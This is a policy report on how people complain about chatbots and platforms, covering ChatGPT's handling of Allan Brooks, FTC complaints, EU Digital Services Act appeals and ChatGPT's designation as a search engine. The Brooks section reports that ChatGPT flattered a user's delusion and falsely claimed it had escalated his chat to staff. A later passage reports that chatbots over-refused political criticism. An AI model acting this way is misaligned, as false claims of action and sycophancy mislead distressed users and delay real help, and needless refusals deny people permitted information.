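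The man was not a party to the case, so he could not defend his access to ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raised this objection and asked whether a court could cut someone off from Gmail in the same way. If OpenAI had acted on Doe's report in November, the man could at least have used its appeal form.

### Allan Brooks and the reports that ChatGPT did not send

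Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, spent about 300 hours over three weeks of May 2025 discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. The chatbot called the theory revolutionary and said it could break the encryption that protects payments. Brooks wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and other bodies. He began to break free of the delusion when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

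Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it wrote that it had submitted several critical flags and that OpenAI's staff would review the session by hand.

None of this was true. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly as a safety researcher, studied the chats, which total more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability since he left, and that the company told him it had not. Adler, quoted in Futurism, writes that "ChatGPT makes a bunch of false promises" and calls this part among the most painful to read.

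A language model can produce such a promise without any link to a reporting system, because an assurance is a likely reply to a distressed person who asks for help. A false confirmation may be worse than silence, because someone who believes that a safety team has the case has a reason to wait rather than try the web form. OpenAI also can't count these complaints among its reports, because they never leave the chat. It could train ChatGPT to say that it can't file reports and to give the address of the form.

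Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support desk and offered full transcripts. He says in his lawsuit that he had to send several emails before a person answered. That agent wrote that his experience went "beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler found the support replies largely generic or misdirected, with advice about personalisation settings, and said that support had not passed the case to the Trust and Safety team. Both descriptions can be right, since a support agent can recognise a serious failure but have no means of getting it fixed.

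OpenAI also had a way to find the problem without a complaint. Adler ran the company's own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on one conversation in which ChatGPT sent Brooks more than 200 messages. The classifiers flagged 83% of those messages for excessive validation and 86% for unwavering agreement. Adler told Nolan that the classifiers' output was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety work. The percentages would be more informative alongside the rates for ordinary chats, since a classifier that flags most friendly replies would be of little use to a reviewer.

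OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. OpenAI did not mention the support desk in its statement.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some people complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The news site FedScoop hosts a file of these complaints about OpenAI, *OpenAI Data Recovery Denial*, named after its first entry. The complaints are one-sided and unverified, but several describe what happened when the writer tried to reach the company.

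One paying subscriber accidentally deleted their account on July 28, 2025, and asked for the data back that day. OpenAI said recovery was technically impossible. Two days later the subscriber asked again, with receipts, and got what the complaint calls a generic denial. A customer in Taiwan reported that commands from ChatGPT had wiped external drives holding evidence for a lawsuit, and that OpenAI's customer service had denied responsibility and provided no human support. Another complainant couldn't find a way to cancel a subscription.

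Many of the entries concern bills, lost files or the withdrawal of older models. One describes a hotel-review scam that merely used OpenAI's name. Other complaints are about outputs. One parent wrote that during a conversation after their son's funeral, ChatGPT had brought up a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The parent began the message by saying that the FTC may not be the right place for it.

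The FTC has received more than 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT, according to Built In, while OpenAI (2025) says its support operation handles millions of requests a year. We can't tell from these complaints how often OpenAI's support fails, because people who were satisfied had no reason to write to the FTC, and many who weren't probably never thought to.

Some of the writers also cite ChatGPT's statements as evidence against OpenAI. The subscriber who lost an account says that ChatGPT admitted to ignoring privacy settings and using the data anyway. A European complainant says that three versions of the chatbot independently confirmed that OpenAI had stolen ideas from private chats. Given the false promises to Brooks, such admissions are worth very little as evidence. They may even hurt the people who send them, because an official who sees an invented admission at the top of a complaint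 may stop reading before the billing error below it.

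## How do complaints and appeals work on social media platforms in the EU?

Under the Digital Services Act, social media users in the EU can contest a platform's decision to remove their posts, and people who report a post can contest a decision to leave it up. Both can ask the platform to review its decision, take the dispute to an independent body for little or no money, and complain to a regulator. The independent body can't force the platform to follow its ruling.

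Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, takes disputes about content that platforms have removed and content they have left up. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes examples of both. In December 2025, a Czech photographer of artistic nudes contested Facebook's removal of a picture in which both nipples were blurred out. In March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist material that Instagram had left up around a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the disputes were about comments comparing Black players to monkeys.

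### From the first report to the regulator

Article 16 of the DSA, on notice and action, sets the rules for reporting illegal content. In the final text published by the Council of the EU, it covers every hosting service, meaning any service that stores information its users supply. The service must let "any individual or entity" report a specific item as illegal, so the sender doesn't have to be a user. It must also make it easy for senders to explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location (usually a web address), provide a name and email address, and state that they are reporting in good faith.

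The platform must confirm receipt and then tell the sender what it decided and how to contest the decision, both "without undue delay", though the article sets no number of days. If software processed the report or made the decision, the platform has to say so. If a report is precise enough to make the illegality obvious without detailed legal study, the platform counts as knowing about the post and can lose its protection from liability by leaving it up.

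Article 16 only mentions illegal content. Comparing a player to a monkey breaks Meta's rules everywhere, but whether it is also a crime depends on national law. This matters because platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Ireland's media regulator takes a generous view of such cases. Someone who reports a breach of a platform's terms and is turned down can still go to an outside body, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *How can I dispute a platform decision?*

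For the photographer, the procedure begins with a statement of reasons, which Article 17 says Facebook must give users by the time it removes a picture. The statement must include the facts, the law or rule that Facebook relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to contest the decision. Platforms don't have to give one to users whose contact details they lack, or to users who send deceptive bulk advertising.

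Under Article 20, both the photographer and the person who reported the comments can complain to the platform free of charge. They have at least six months from the day the platform informs them of its decision. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Suitably qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means", although it can still use software for most of the process.

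Users can take a dispute to an out-of-court body without complaining to the platform first. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets them choose any certified body that handles their sort of dispute. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years, after checking that it is independent of platforms and users and has the necessary expertise. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 if the case is highly complex. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the body finds manifest bad faith. Both sides must engage in good faith, but a platform may refuse if a dispute over the same material and the same grounds has already been settled.

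Article 53 allows complaints to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. A complaint must allege that the platform broke the DSA, such as by giving no reasons for a removal. A bad judgement about nudity may not be enough. The photographer would write to the Czech coordinator, which could pass the complaint to the country where the platform has its main establishment. A coordinator can order a platform to end an infringement, and fines can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The Commission can also act against platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

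| Step | Who can use it | Deadline | Cost to the person | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of illegal content (Article 16) | Anyone | Reply "without undue delay" | No fee mentioned | It is the platform's own decision |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Users whose post or account the platform restricts | By the time the restriction starts | None | It only explains the decision |
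| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Those users, and anyone who sent a report | At least six months to file; reply "without undue delay" | Free | The platform must reverse a decision that the complaint shows to be unfounded |
| Out-of-court body (Article 21) | The same people | 90 days, or up to 180 | Free or a nominal fee | No |
| Complaint to the coordinator (Article 53) | Users, and organisations acting for them | None | No fee mentioned | An order does, but a complaint may not lead to one |

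Users can also go to court at any stage, and Article 54 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets them seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of the Act. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' material to the public. Most small companies are exempt from these two articles.

People who don't use a platform have unusually good rights under the Digital Services Act. If Jane Doe's former boyfriend had posted his reports about her on Facebook, and she lived in the EU, she could have flagged them as illegal without an account and contested a refusal to act. Articles 20 and 21 expressly cover people who have flagged content. Article 53 doesn't expressly mention them, so her right to complain to the regulator would be less certain. It is harder to say whether any of this applies to a chatbot's answer, since there may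 be no post or web address to flag.

### How often platforms change their decisions

According to the European Commission, users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million decisions about posts, accounts and other items.

The companies' reports for the second half of 2025 are easier to compare because they were the first to follow a common EU template. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures for the very large platforms. Of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes were disclosed, the companies wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%).

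| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

The 39.1% figure excludes Google Search. The overall rate would be about 28% if Google had rejected all of those 17.8 million complaints, and about 56% if it had accepted them all. The companies also differ in what they count as a complaint. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists newer reports, which the companies published in August 2026.

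A platform's reversal rate depends heavily on who complains, so the table doesn't show that TikTok makes almost five times as many mistakes as YouTube. Suppose that two platforms each wrongly delete 100 posts, and that all 100 people affected on each platform complain and win. If another 100 people whose posts were rightly deleted complain to the first platform, its reversal rate is 50%. If 900 such people complain to the second, its rate is 10%, although both platforms made the same number of mistakes.

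The DSA requires platforms to stop processing complaints for a time from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded complaints". Maynard counted 1.65 million of these suspensions, 1.5 million of them by YouTube. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so its figures could look similar if it were wrongly rejecting good complaints.

High rates are also hard to interpret. SHEIN may be removing products carelessly, or it may be removing them for good reason and restoring them once sellers supply a missing document. A platform could also raise its rate by accepting nearly every complaint without reading it, which would restore scams along with innocent posts.

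TikTok removed about 112 million items in the same half-year, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. For every 100 removals, it received about 14 complaints and reversed about six decisions. These ratios are rough because some complaints concern accounts or reports that TikTok rejected. Still, TikTok users seem to complain several times as often as people whom Anthropic bans from Claude, who file about 3.5 appeals per 100 bans. People who lose one video keep their account and can probably complain with a few taps, which may explain part of the difference.

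A reversal rate shows how many people got a decision changed by complaining, which at TikTok was about seven million in six months. As with Anthropic's bans, it leaves out mistakes that nobody contested, and it can't show whether the rejected complaints deserved to fail. It also doesn't reflect how long a reversal took, so a campaign post that a platform restores the day after the election counts as a success.

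### Why so few disputes go further

According to Maynard, users took 14,989 disputes about the very large platforms to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes in that period and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them.

Many users may not know that out-of-court dispute settlement bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, complains that platforms don't tell people about this option. The Centre has a direct interest in attracting cases, but independent audits support its complaint. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the audits of 21 very large platforms and two search engines. The services most often failed in their duty to notify people promptly of decisions on their reports and include the options for redress.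 Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the audit reports, up from 15% a year earlier.

That figure covers late notices as well as incomplete ones, so it doesn't mean that 43% of platforms leave out the options for redress. But the auditors also found that many statements of reasons lacked information on redress, and that many templates for decisions on internal complaints did not mention the out-of-court bodies. Some platforms also made people log in before they could report anything, which shuts out people without accounts, although Article 16 is meant to let them report content too.

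The share of auditors' opinions that were negative fell from 11% to 6% across all the DSA's duties. Platforms appear to be following the law better overall, but getting worse at telling people how to challenge them. Users who don't hear about Article 21 from the platform have little reason to look for it.

Regulators mostly look at a platform's systems as a whole, not at individual complaints. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, 15 of which had led to investigations. It had concluded three of those investigations, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. Most of the requests concerned the risk assessments that the largest platforms must carry out. An investigation of that kind could eventually improve how a platform handles complaints, but it would be a slow way for a user to get a removed photograph restored.

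### Appeals Centre Europe

The Irish regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe in September 2024 to hear disputes about social media platforms' own rules. The Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and is free for users. If a dispute is within its remit, it asks the platform for the post and decides whether the platform applied its rules correctly. It does not rule on whether a post is illegal.

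Appeals Centre Europe reported that it received nearly 10,000 disputes and made just over 1,500 decisions in its first ten months or so, up to August 2025. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions, taking an average of 65 days.

The Centre saw the disputed material in only 2,907 of those cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the post and the Centre ruled for the user by default, which it can do once the platform has had 30 days to respond. If the post is still online, the Centre may instead open the user's link and decide on the merits.

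| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the material | Overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left up a reported post | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The default figures in the table are approximate, and the last includes a few disputes about pages and groups.

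Default decisions probably explain most of the 85.5% defeat rate that Maynard found for platforms across all out-of-court bodies. At Appeals Centre Europe, counting them raises the share of decisions against the platform from 59% to 88%. Maynard suggests other explanations: stronger cases may survive to this stage, or platforms may be too easy on themselves. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. Maynard's later figure could be this much higher even if the platforms' judgement had not got worse.

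Even the 59% is a poor estimate of how often platforms are wrong. Many of the disputes about posts that platforms had left up came from organisations that monitor hate speech, which presumably pick clear examples and know the rules well. In one set of more than 1,000 such cases from three organisations, the Centre disagreed with the platform 68% of the time. The results also vary a lot by subject. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up reported hate speech, but only 31% of those on misinformation, which suggests that it doesn't simply side with whoever complains.

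The procedure works worst for account suspensions. Meta supplied the material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. In the other cases, users got rulings in their favour that were not based on the evidence. Meta had no duty to obey these rulings and little reason to be persuaded by them. The Centre hears every week from people frustrated by this outcome.

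### The platforms' reply

Appeals Centre Europe reports that the platforms give several explanations. In some cases they say they can't find the content, although the Centre says the user has supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. Sometimes they send the text of the user's profile instead of the content. Some argue that suspensions for repeatedly sharing possibly violating material fall outside Article 21, and YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA altogether. The Centre rejects both interpretations.

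Article 21 requires platforms to engage in good faith, but does not explicitly require them to hand over a post within 30 days, or at all. Still, it is hard to see how a platform could engage in good faith with a dispute about a post while withholding the post. The platforms, national regulators, the Commission and the dispute bodies are now working out recommended practices, which may settle what a platform has to send.

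Before most of these cases arose, CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) had raised a different objection on behalf of technology companies. It warned that bodies with uneven or insufficient expertise could reach inconsistent decisions and serve users badly. This is a reasonable concern, because users choose which body hears their case and could favour one known for ruling their way. But when platforms withhold the evidence, it is difficult to find out how good the bodies' judgement is.

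Cooperation has improved with one platform, YouTube. In the Centre's early months, YouTube sent it no content, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and begun to send material.

Winning on the evidence doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Vigilia Tech won all 20 cases that the Centre had reviewed by the time of its report, yet several of the racist posts were still on Instagram. The Czech photographer did get a remedy. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta put it back in March 2026, about three months after the dispute began.

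The Centre sent platforms about 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. About a third of the decisions favoured the platform, but several hundred of the others had apparently changed nothing. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of out-of-court decisions they implement, but the Centre says it still doesn't get consistent information about whether they implement its decisions.

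### Meta's Oversight Board

Before the EU adopted the DSA, Meta had created a voluntary appeals body, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. Its members included academics, media veterans and civil society figures. The board reviews selected appeals against Meta's decisions and issues binding rulings on posts and non-binding advice on policy, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes.

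Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on the post in a case, whether the Board reviews the case in depth or speeds it up because of urgent events. The Board also uses a short form of decision when Meta changes its mind after the Board has selected a case, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. In those cases, selection alone gets the user a second look that the ordinary appeal didn't provide. Users whose cases are not selected get no direct benefit from the Board.

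The Board's policy advice can affect many more people. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). One concerned posts that Meta restricts after a government says they break local law. Following the Board's guidance, Meta made its notices to the affected users more specific, and it says it now notifies nearly all of them.

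The share of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta follows depends on what counts as following them. Meta implemented about 75% of them between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, but counts those implemented, in progress, or already Meta's practice by the company's own account. Meta also decides for itself when a recommendation is complete. In its update for the second half of 2025, it declared one on transparency complete because it considered its existing reports detailed and broad enough.

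Meta also funds the Board. In May 2026 it committed enough money to keep the Board running through 2028, though the Board did not disclose the amount, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The money goes into a trust, which gives the Board some protection if Meta objects to a ruling, but Meta can still decide whether to renew the funding.

Turner reports that in the second half of 2025 the Board agreed for the first time to examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Appeals Centre Europe almost never gets the evidence in disputes over disabled accounts. A good recommendation from the Board could help far more users than a few individual rulings, but Meta would be free to reject it.

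The Board has also started to address AI, partly through its usual work of reviewing posts. In September 2026 it called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritise AI-made content when people report it, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (Bell, 2026).

In July 2026 the Oversight Board also published a study of ten commercial chatbot models from six companies. The models refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, against 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026). Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) described the study as part of an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond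 Meta. In October the Board appealed directly to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, writes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the Board now aims to help the wider technology industry, as well as Meta, with AI. So far it has done this through research and advice. It sent freedom of information requests to five countries, asking whether their governments had pressed companies to change chatbots' answers, and all five declined. The Board's binding case procedure still covers only Meta's decisions about posts, so people can't use it to challenge a chatbot's answer when the chatbot refuses their question or accuses them of a made-up crime.

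## Do EU complaint rights cover what a chatbot says?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) probably doesn't cover a chatbot's answer in a private chat. It is more useful when someone shares the chat, publishes a customised chatbot or posts the output on a social network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent OpenAI 20 reports about ChatGPT, and OpenAI replied to one. Whether it could lawfully leave the other 19 unanswered depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers were illegal and partly on whether the DSA covers them. If the Center had sent Meta 20 reports of illegal Instagram comments, Meta would have had to acknowledge each one and send a decision.

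### Information supplied by users

The DSA regulates intermediaries, which handle information for other people. The final text from the Council of the EU lists three kinds: services that transmit users' information, services that copy it temporarily to speed up transmission, and hosting services, which store "information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". A recipient is anyone who uses the service. Only hosting services must accept reports under Article 16, and Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which are hosts that also publish users' material.

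When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, he provided only the question, and OpenAI's model generated the story about the murdered children. OpenAI may then have stored the story in his chat history, arguably at his request, since people expect to be able to reopen old chats.

Hacker and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, as Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) recount in *Between search and platform*. They argued that the model produces the text, even though users ask for the information. They also pointed to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a service can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting users' content. A company whose model writes the content is even less neutral.

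Article 16 of the Act covers "specific items of information" on a service, and the definition of illegal content doesn't depend on who wrote it. If OpenAI hosts chats at all, a report could arguably concern anything stored in them, including the model's replies. This reading is a stretch, because the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, describe the reporting duty as one for companies that store information provided by users. Under the recitals, if a company offers some services that the Act covers and others that it doesn't, the rules apply only to the covered services.

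Holmen might not lose much if the objection is right. The DSA exempts hosts from liability for users' illegal material until they know about it, but the exemption doesn't cover information the company itself provides. If the murder story is OpenAI's own, Holmen can't report it under Article 16, but OpenAI also loses the hosting defence. Whether the company is liable then depends on national law.

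### The argument for treating ChatGPT as a host

Lorente and Gardhouse of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, argue that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a host, with some features of an online platform.

They begin with search engines in general. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, but it lists only the three kinds of intermediary service above. They argue that a search engine must therefore be one of the three, and that hosting fits best because search engines store people's queries to improve and personalise results. Lawmakers also rejected a proposal to give search engines a separate category.

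They also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine, because it can search the web and return an answer with links, and the DSA allows results "in any format". A recital in the EU's AI Act supports this by describing a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single output. They would count ChatGPT as a search engine even when it answers without searching, because it meets the same need for information. That is harder to accept, since the DSA's definition requires searches of websites, and a model answering from its weights doesn't search any.

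Finally, they argue that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts and the instructions and files that people upload to build GPTs. The GPT material is the easy case, because builders upload it to have it stored. Users only implicitly ask for their prompts to be stored, but ChatGPT needs the earlier prompts to carry on a conversation, and users can return to them weeks later. A search engine's record of old queries seems a weaker example of hosting, since few people who type a query are asking anyone to keep it.

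Even if every step of this argument is right, Holmen can't use Article 16. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that a model's outputs don't meet the definition of hosting. They mainly want to bring ChatGPT under the DSA's rules on risk, which apply if the service qualifies. But to report an illegal statement, a person needs the statement itself to fall under the Act.

### From private chats to public posts

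The table gives the likeliest reading for each feature. Neither the DSA nor the Commission's designation of ChatGPT settles all of these points.

| Feature | Report illegal content (Article 16)? | Contest the decision (Articles 20 and 21)? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer in a private chat | Probably not | No |
| An answer based on a web search | Arguable for a linked page, doubtful for the model's own wording | Probably not |
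| A chat that a user shares by link | Probably | Arguable |
| A GPT in the public store | Yes, for what the builder supplied | Probably |
| An output that a user posts on a social network | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot's own reply on a social network | Probably | Probably, but the network could object |

When a chatbot answers from search results, the linked page and the model's summary need separate treatment. OpenAI can block a reported page from ChatGPT's search results, according to its report for 2024. But if the model misstates an accurate page, blocking that page removes a good source without fixing the model.

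Sharing a chat removes several of the practical problems with outputs. The link provides the web address that a report under Article 16 needs, everyone who opens it sees the same words, and OpenAI can disable it. Because the user chose to publish the conversation, the user arguably now provides all of it, including the chatbot's replies, much as someone who posts a newspaper clipping provides the clipping.

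It is less clear whether shared links make ChatGPT an online platform. Lorente and Gardhouse think they don't, because the chats don't appear in a public directory or feed. But the DSA's test is whether a potentially unlimited number of people can get access without the sender deciding whom to admit, and anyone who has the link can open it and pass it on. Jane Doe's former boyfriend circulated his reports about her as documents, which OpenAI doesn't host. If she lived in the EU and he had circulated them as shared chats instead, she could probably have reported the links.

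Public GPTs are closer to ordinary posts. Suppose a pupil builds a GPT to spread lies about a named teacher and puts it in the store, where any registered user can find it. The teacher could report the GPT and, if OpenAI refused to act, would have a good case for an appeal and an outside review. If ordinary ChatGPT generated the same false claims in a pupil's private chat, the teacher would have neither. The DSA exempts minor features that can't work without a larger service, and OpenAI could argue that the store qualifies. It hasn't done so in its published reports, where it cites Article 20.

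Once a user posts a chatbot-made picture on a social network, it is treated like any other picture. Meta has also let people publish their conversations with its assistant, and Lorente and Gardhouse say this arguably brings the assistant within the definition of a platform. Grok's replies on X are slightly harder to classify because X and Grok's maker belong to the same corporate group, so X could argue that no user provided them. But that argument would also weaken X's claim to the liability shield.

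Account bans are different because the company is usually judging what the user wrote. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give reasons when it suspends an account over information the user provided. If storing prompts counts as hosting, a novelist in the EU whom OpenAI bans over a violent chapter has a decent claim to a statement of reasons. OpenAI otherwise says only that it "may" explain. To use Articles 20 and 21 as well, the novelist would have to show that the ban fell under the platform part of the service. A ban for using Claude from an unsupported country probably falls outside all three articles, because it isn't based on information the user supplied.

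The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers little help when a chatbot refuses to answer. Its appeals cover removals, restrictions and suspensions, but a chatbot that declines to answer a nurse's question hasn't removed anything she wrote.

### How the companies read the law

OpenAI appears to accept a broad reading. The cover letter to its report for 2025 lists ChatGPT itself among the covered services, not just its search function. The letter cites Article 16 for reports and Article 21 for disputes, and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20.

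In its report for 2024, OpenAI explained that its entry for ChatGPT covered account terminations for content violations and the moderation of particular features. None of the measures it listed corrected the model's output. OpenAI lets people report a single response through its form, but a company can accept more reports than the law requires without conceding that it owes each sender a decision.

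Anthropic takes a narrower view, reporting that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, without listing them. The enforcement it describes is blocking web addresses through an outside search provider and acting against accounts. Anthropic presents the training that shapes Claude's answers as an extra protection that also applies outside the DSA's scope. This fits the view that the DSA covers users' conduct and web links but not Claude's own words.

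Anthropic's position is probably closer to the text of the law, but less useful to someone with a complaint, who can't tell from the report whether a false answer, a shared chat or a ban is covered. OpenAI at least names its services, though a reader could easily take "ChatGPT" to mean everything ChatGPT writes.

Smaller companies also offer reporting routes under the DSA. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?* promises information on how to report illegal content. Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi, tells users to send Article 16 reports through the settings menu inside Pi. This is a poor fit for Article 16, which lets any individual or entity report, because a person whom Pi has defamed in someone else's chat may not have an account.

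### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot that the Commission designated as a very large online search engine, the DSA's category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). For the six months to the end of September, OpenAI reports about 185.6 million. Both figures cover only the search function.

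The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can search the web to do so, PPC Land reports. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, an analysis by the law firm Burges Salmon, concludes that the Commission looks at what a service does rather than what its maker calls it. Other chatbots that search the web could therefore be treated the same way if they grow large enough. Claude's EU audience was "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Designated point of contact for users in the EU*.

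The designation doesn't settle the status of ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which covered the app's social network but not its messages. They see a case for including chat in OpenAI's risk assessment anyway, because the assessment must cover a service's "related systems". ChatGPT's design supports this argument. It can search without being asked, so a single conversation may mix search answers with ordinary ones, and an assessment limited to the search answers would be fairly useless.

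These are the main additions that bear on complaints:

| Duty | What OpenAI must do | Possible benefit to an affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Examine serious risks every year, and before launching features likely to affect them critically | OpenAI has to consider harm to privacy, children, and physical and mental health |
| Mitigation | Take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds | It may improve its safeguards or the way it handles reports |
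| Independent audit | Pay for an outside check every year | An auditor may find that reports go unanswered |
| Researcher access | Give approved researchers data for studying these risks | Researchers can look for failures that no single user could see |
| Transparency reports | Publish moderation figures at least every six months | The public can see complaints and reversals more often |
| Terms of service | Publish a short summary that includes the available remedies, and offer the terms in the official languages of every member state it serves | Users can find out more easily where to complain |

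The duties start four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and PPC Land gives nearly the same date, the end of December. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November, which is a month too early.

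OpenAI must finish its first risk assessment by the starting date, but companies don't have to publish the assessment until three months after they receive an audit report. If OpenAI's first audit takes a year, the public might not be able to read the assessment until early 2028.

None of these duties gives a person a new right to contest an answer. Holmen couldn't use the risk assessment to demand a ruling on the murder story. Articles 20 and 21 apply to very large search engines only if they are also platforms.

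People may still benefit indirectly. The DSA's examples of mitigation include handling reports faster and better, and giving children tools to report abuse or get support. If OpenAI found in its assessment that its reporting form regularly failed teenagers, the Commission could press it to fix the form. Fixing the form would help the next person in Mimi's position more than a reply would have helped her.

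Enforcement could take a while. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land. Researcher access has been slow too. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them. Vermeulen and Lemoine do give one promising example, in which the research group AlgorithmWatch is using this access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A similar project could examine how often ChatGPT falsely accuses private people of crimes.

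Individuals can also complain to a national regulator that OpenAI has broken the DSA, but they could do that before the designation. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so such a complaint would normally end up with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The chance of action may be low, since PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator acted on only 1.3% of complaints in its first year.

### Reaching a human being

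Article 12 of the DSA gives chatbot users one right that doesn't depend on who counts as the author of an answer. It requires every intermediary service, including a search engine, to give its users a single point of contact. Users must be able to choose how they communicate, and the means offered "shall not solely rely on automated tools".

OpenAI's single point of contact for EU users is an AI chat interface. OpenAI adds that users can also call 1-888-GPT-0090.

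The recitals to the Council of the EU text list chatbots as a possible means of contact, along with telephone numbers, email addresses and web forms, provided that users know they are talking to one. But companies should also let people choose a means of contact that isn't purely automated. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, interprets this the same way in *Obligations for all providers of intermediary services*.

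An AI chat with no way to reach a person would therefore not comply. OpenAI's compliance depends on whether the chat hands people over to staff when they ask, or whether a person answers the telephone. OpenAI promises neither on its page about the DSA. The telephone number also begins with a North American freephone prefix, so callers in Europe may have to pay or may not get through at all. OpenAI asks people to write in English and replies in English even if they don't. The telephone line probably gives OpenAI a defence on paper, but a weak one unless people in Europe can use it.

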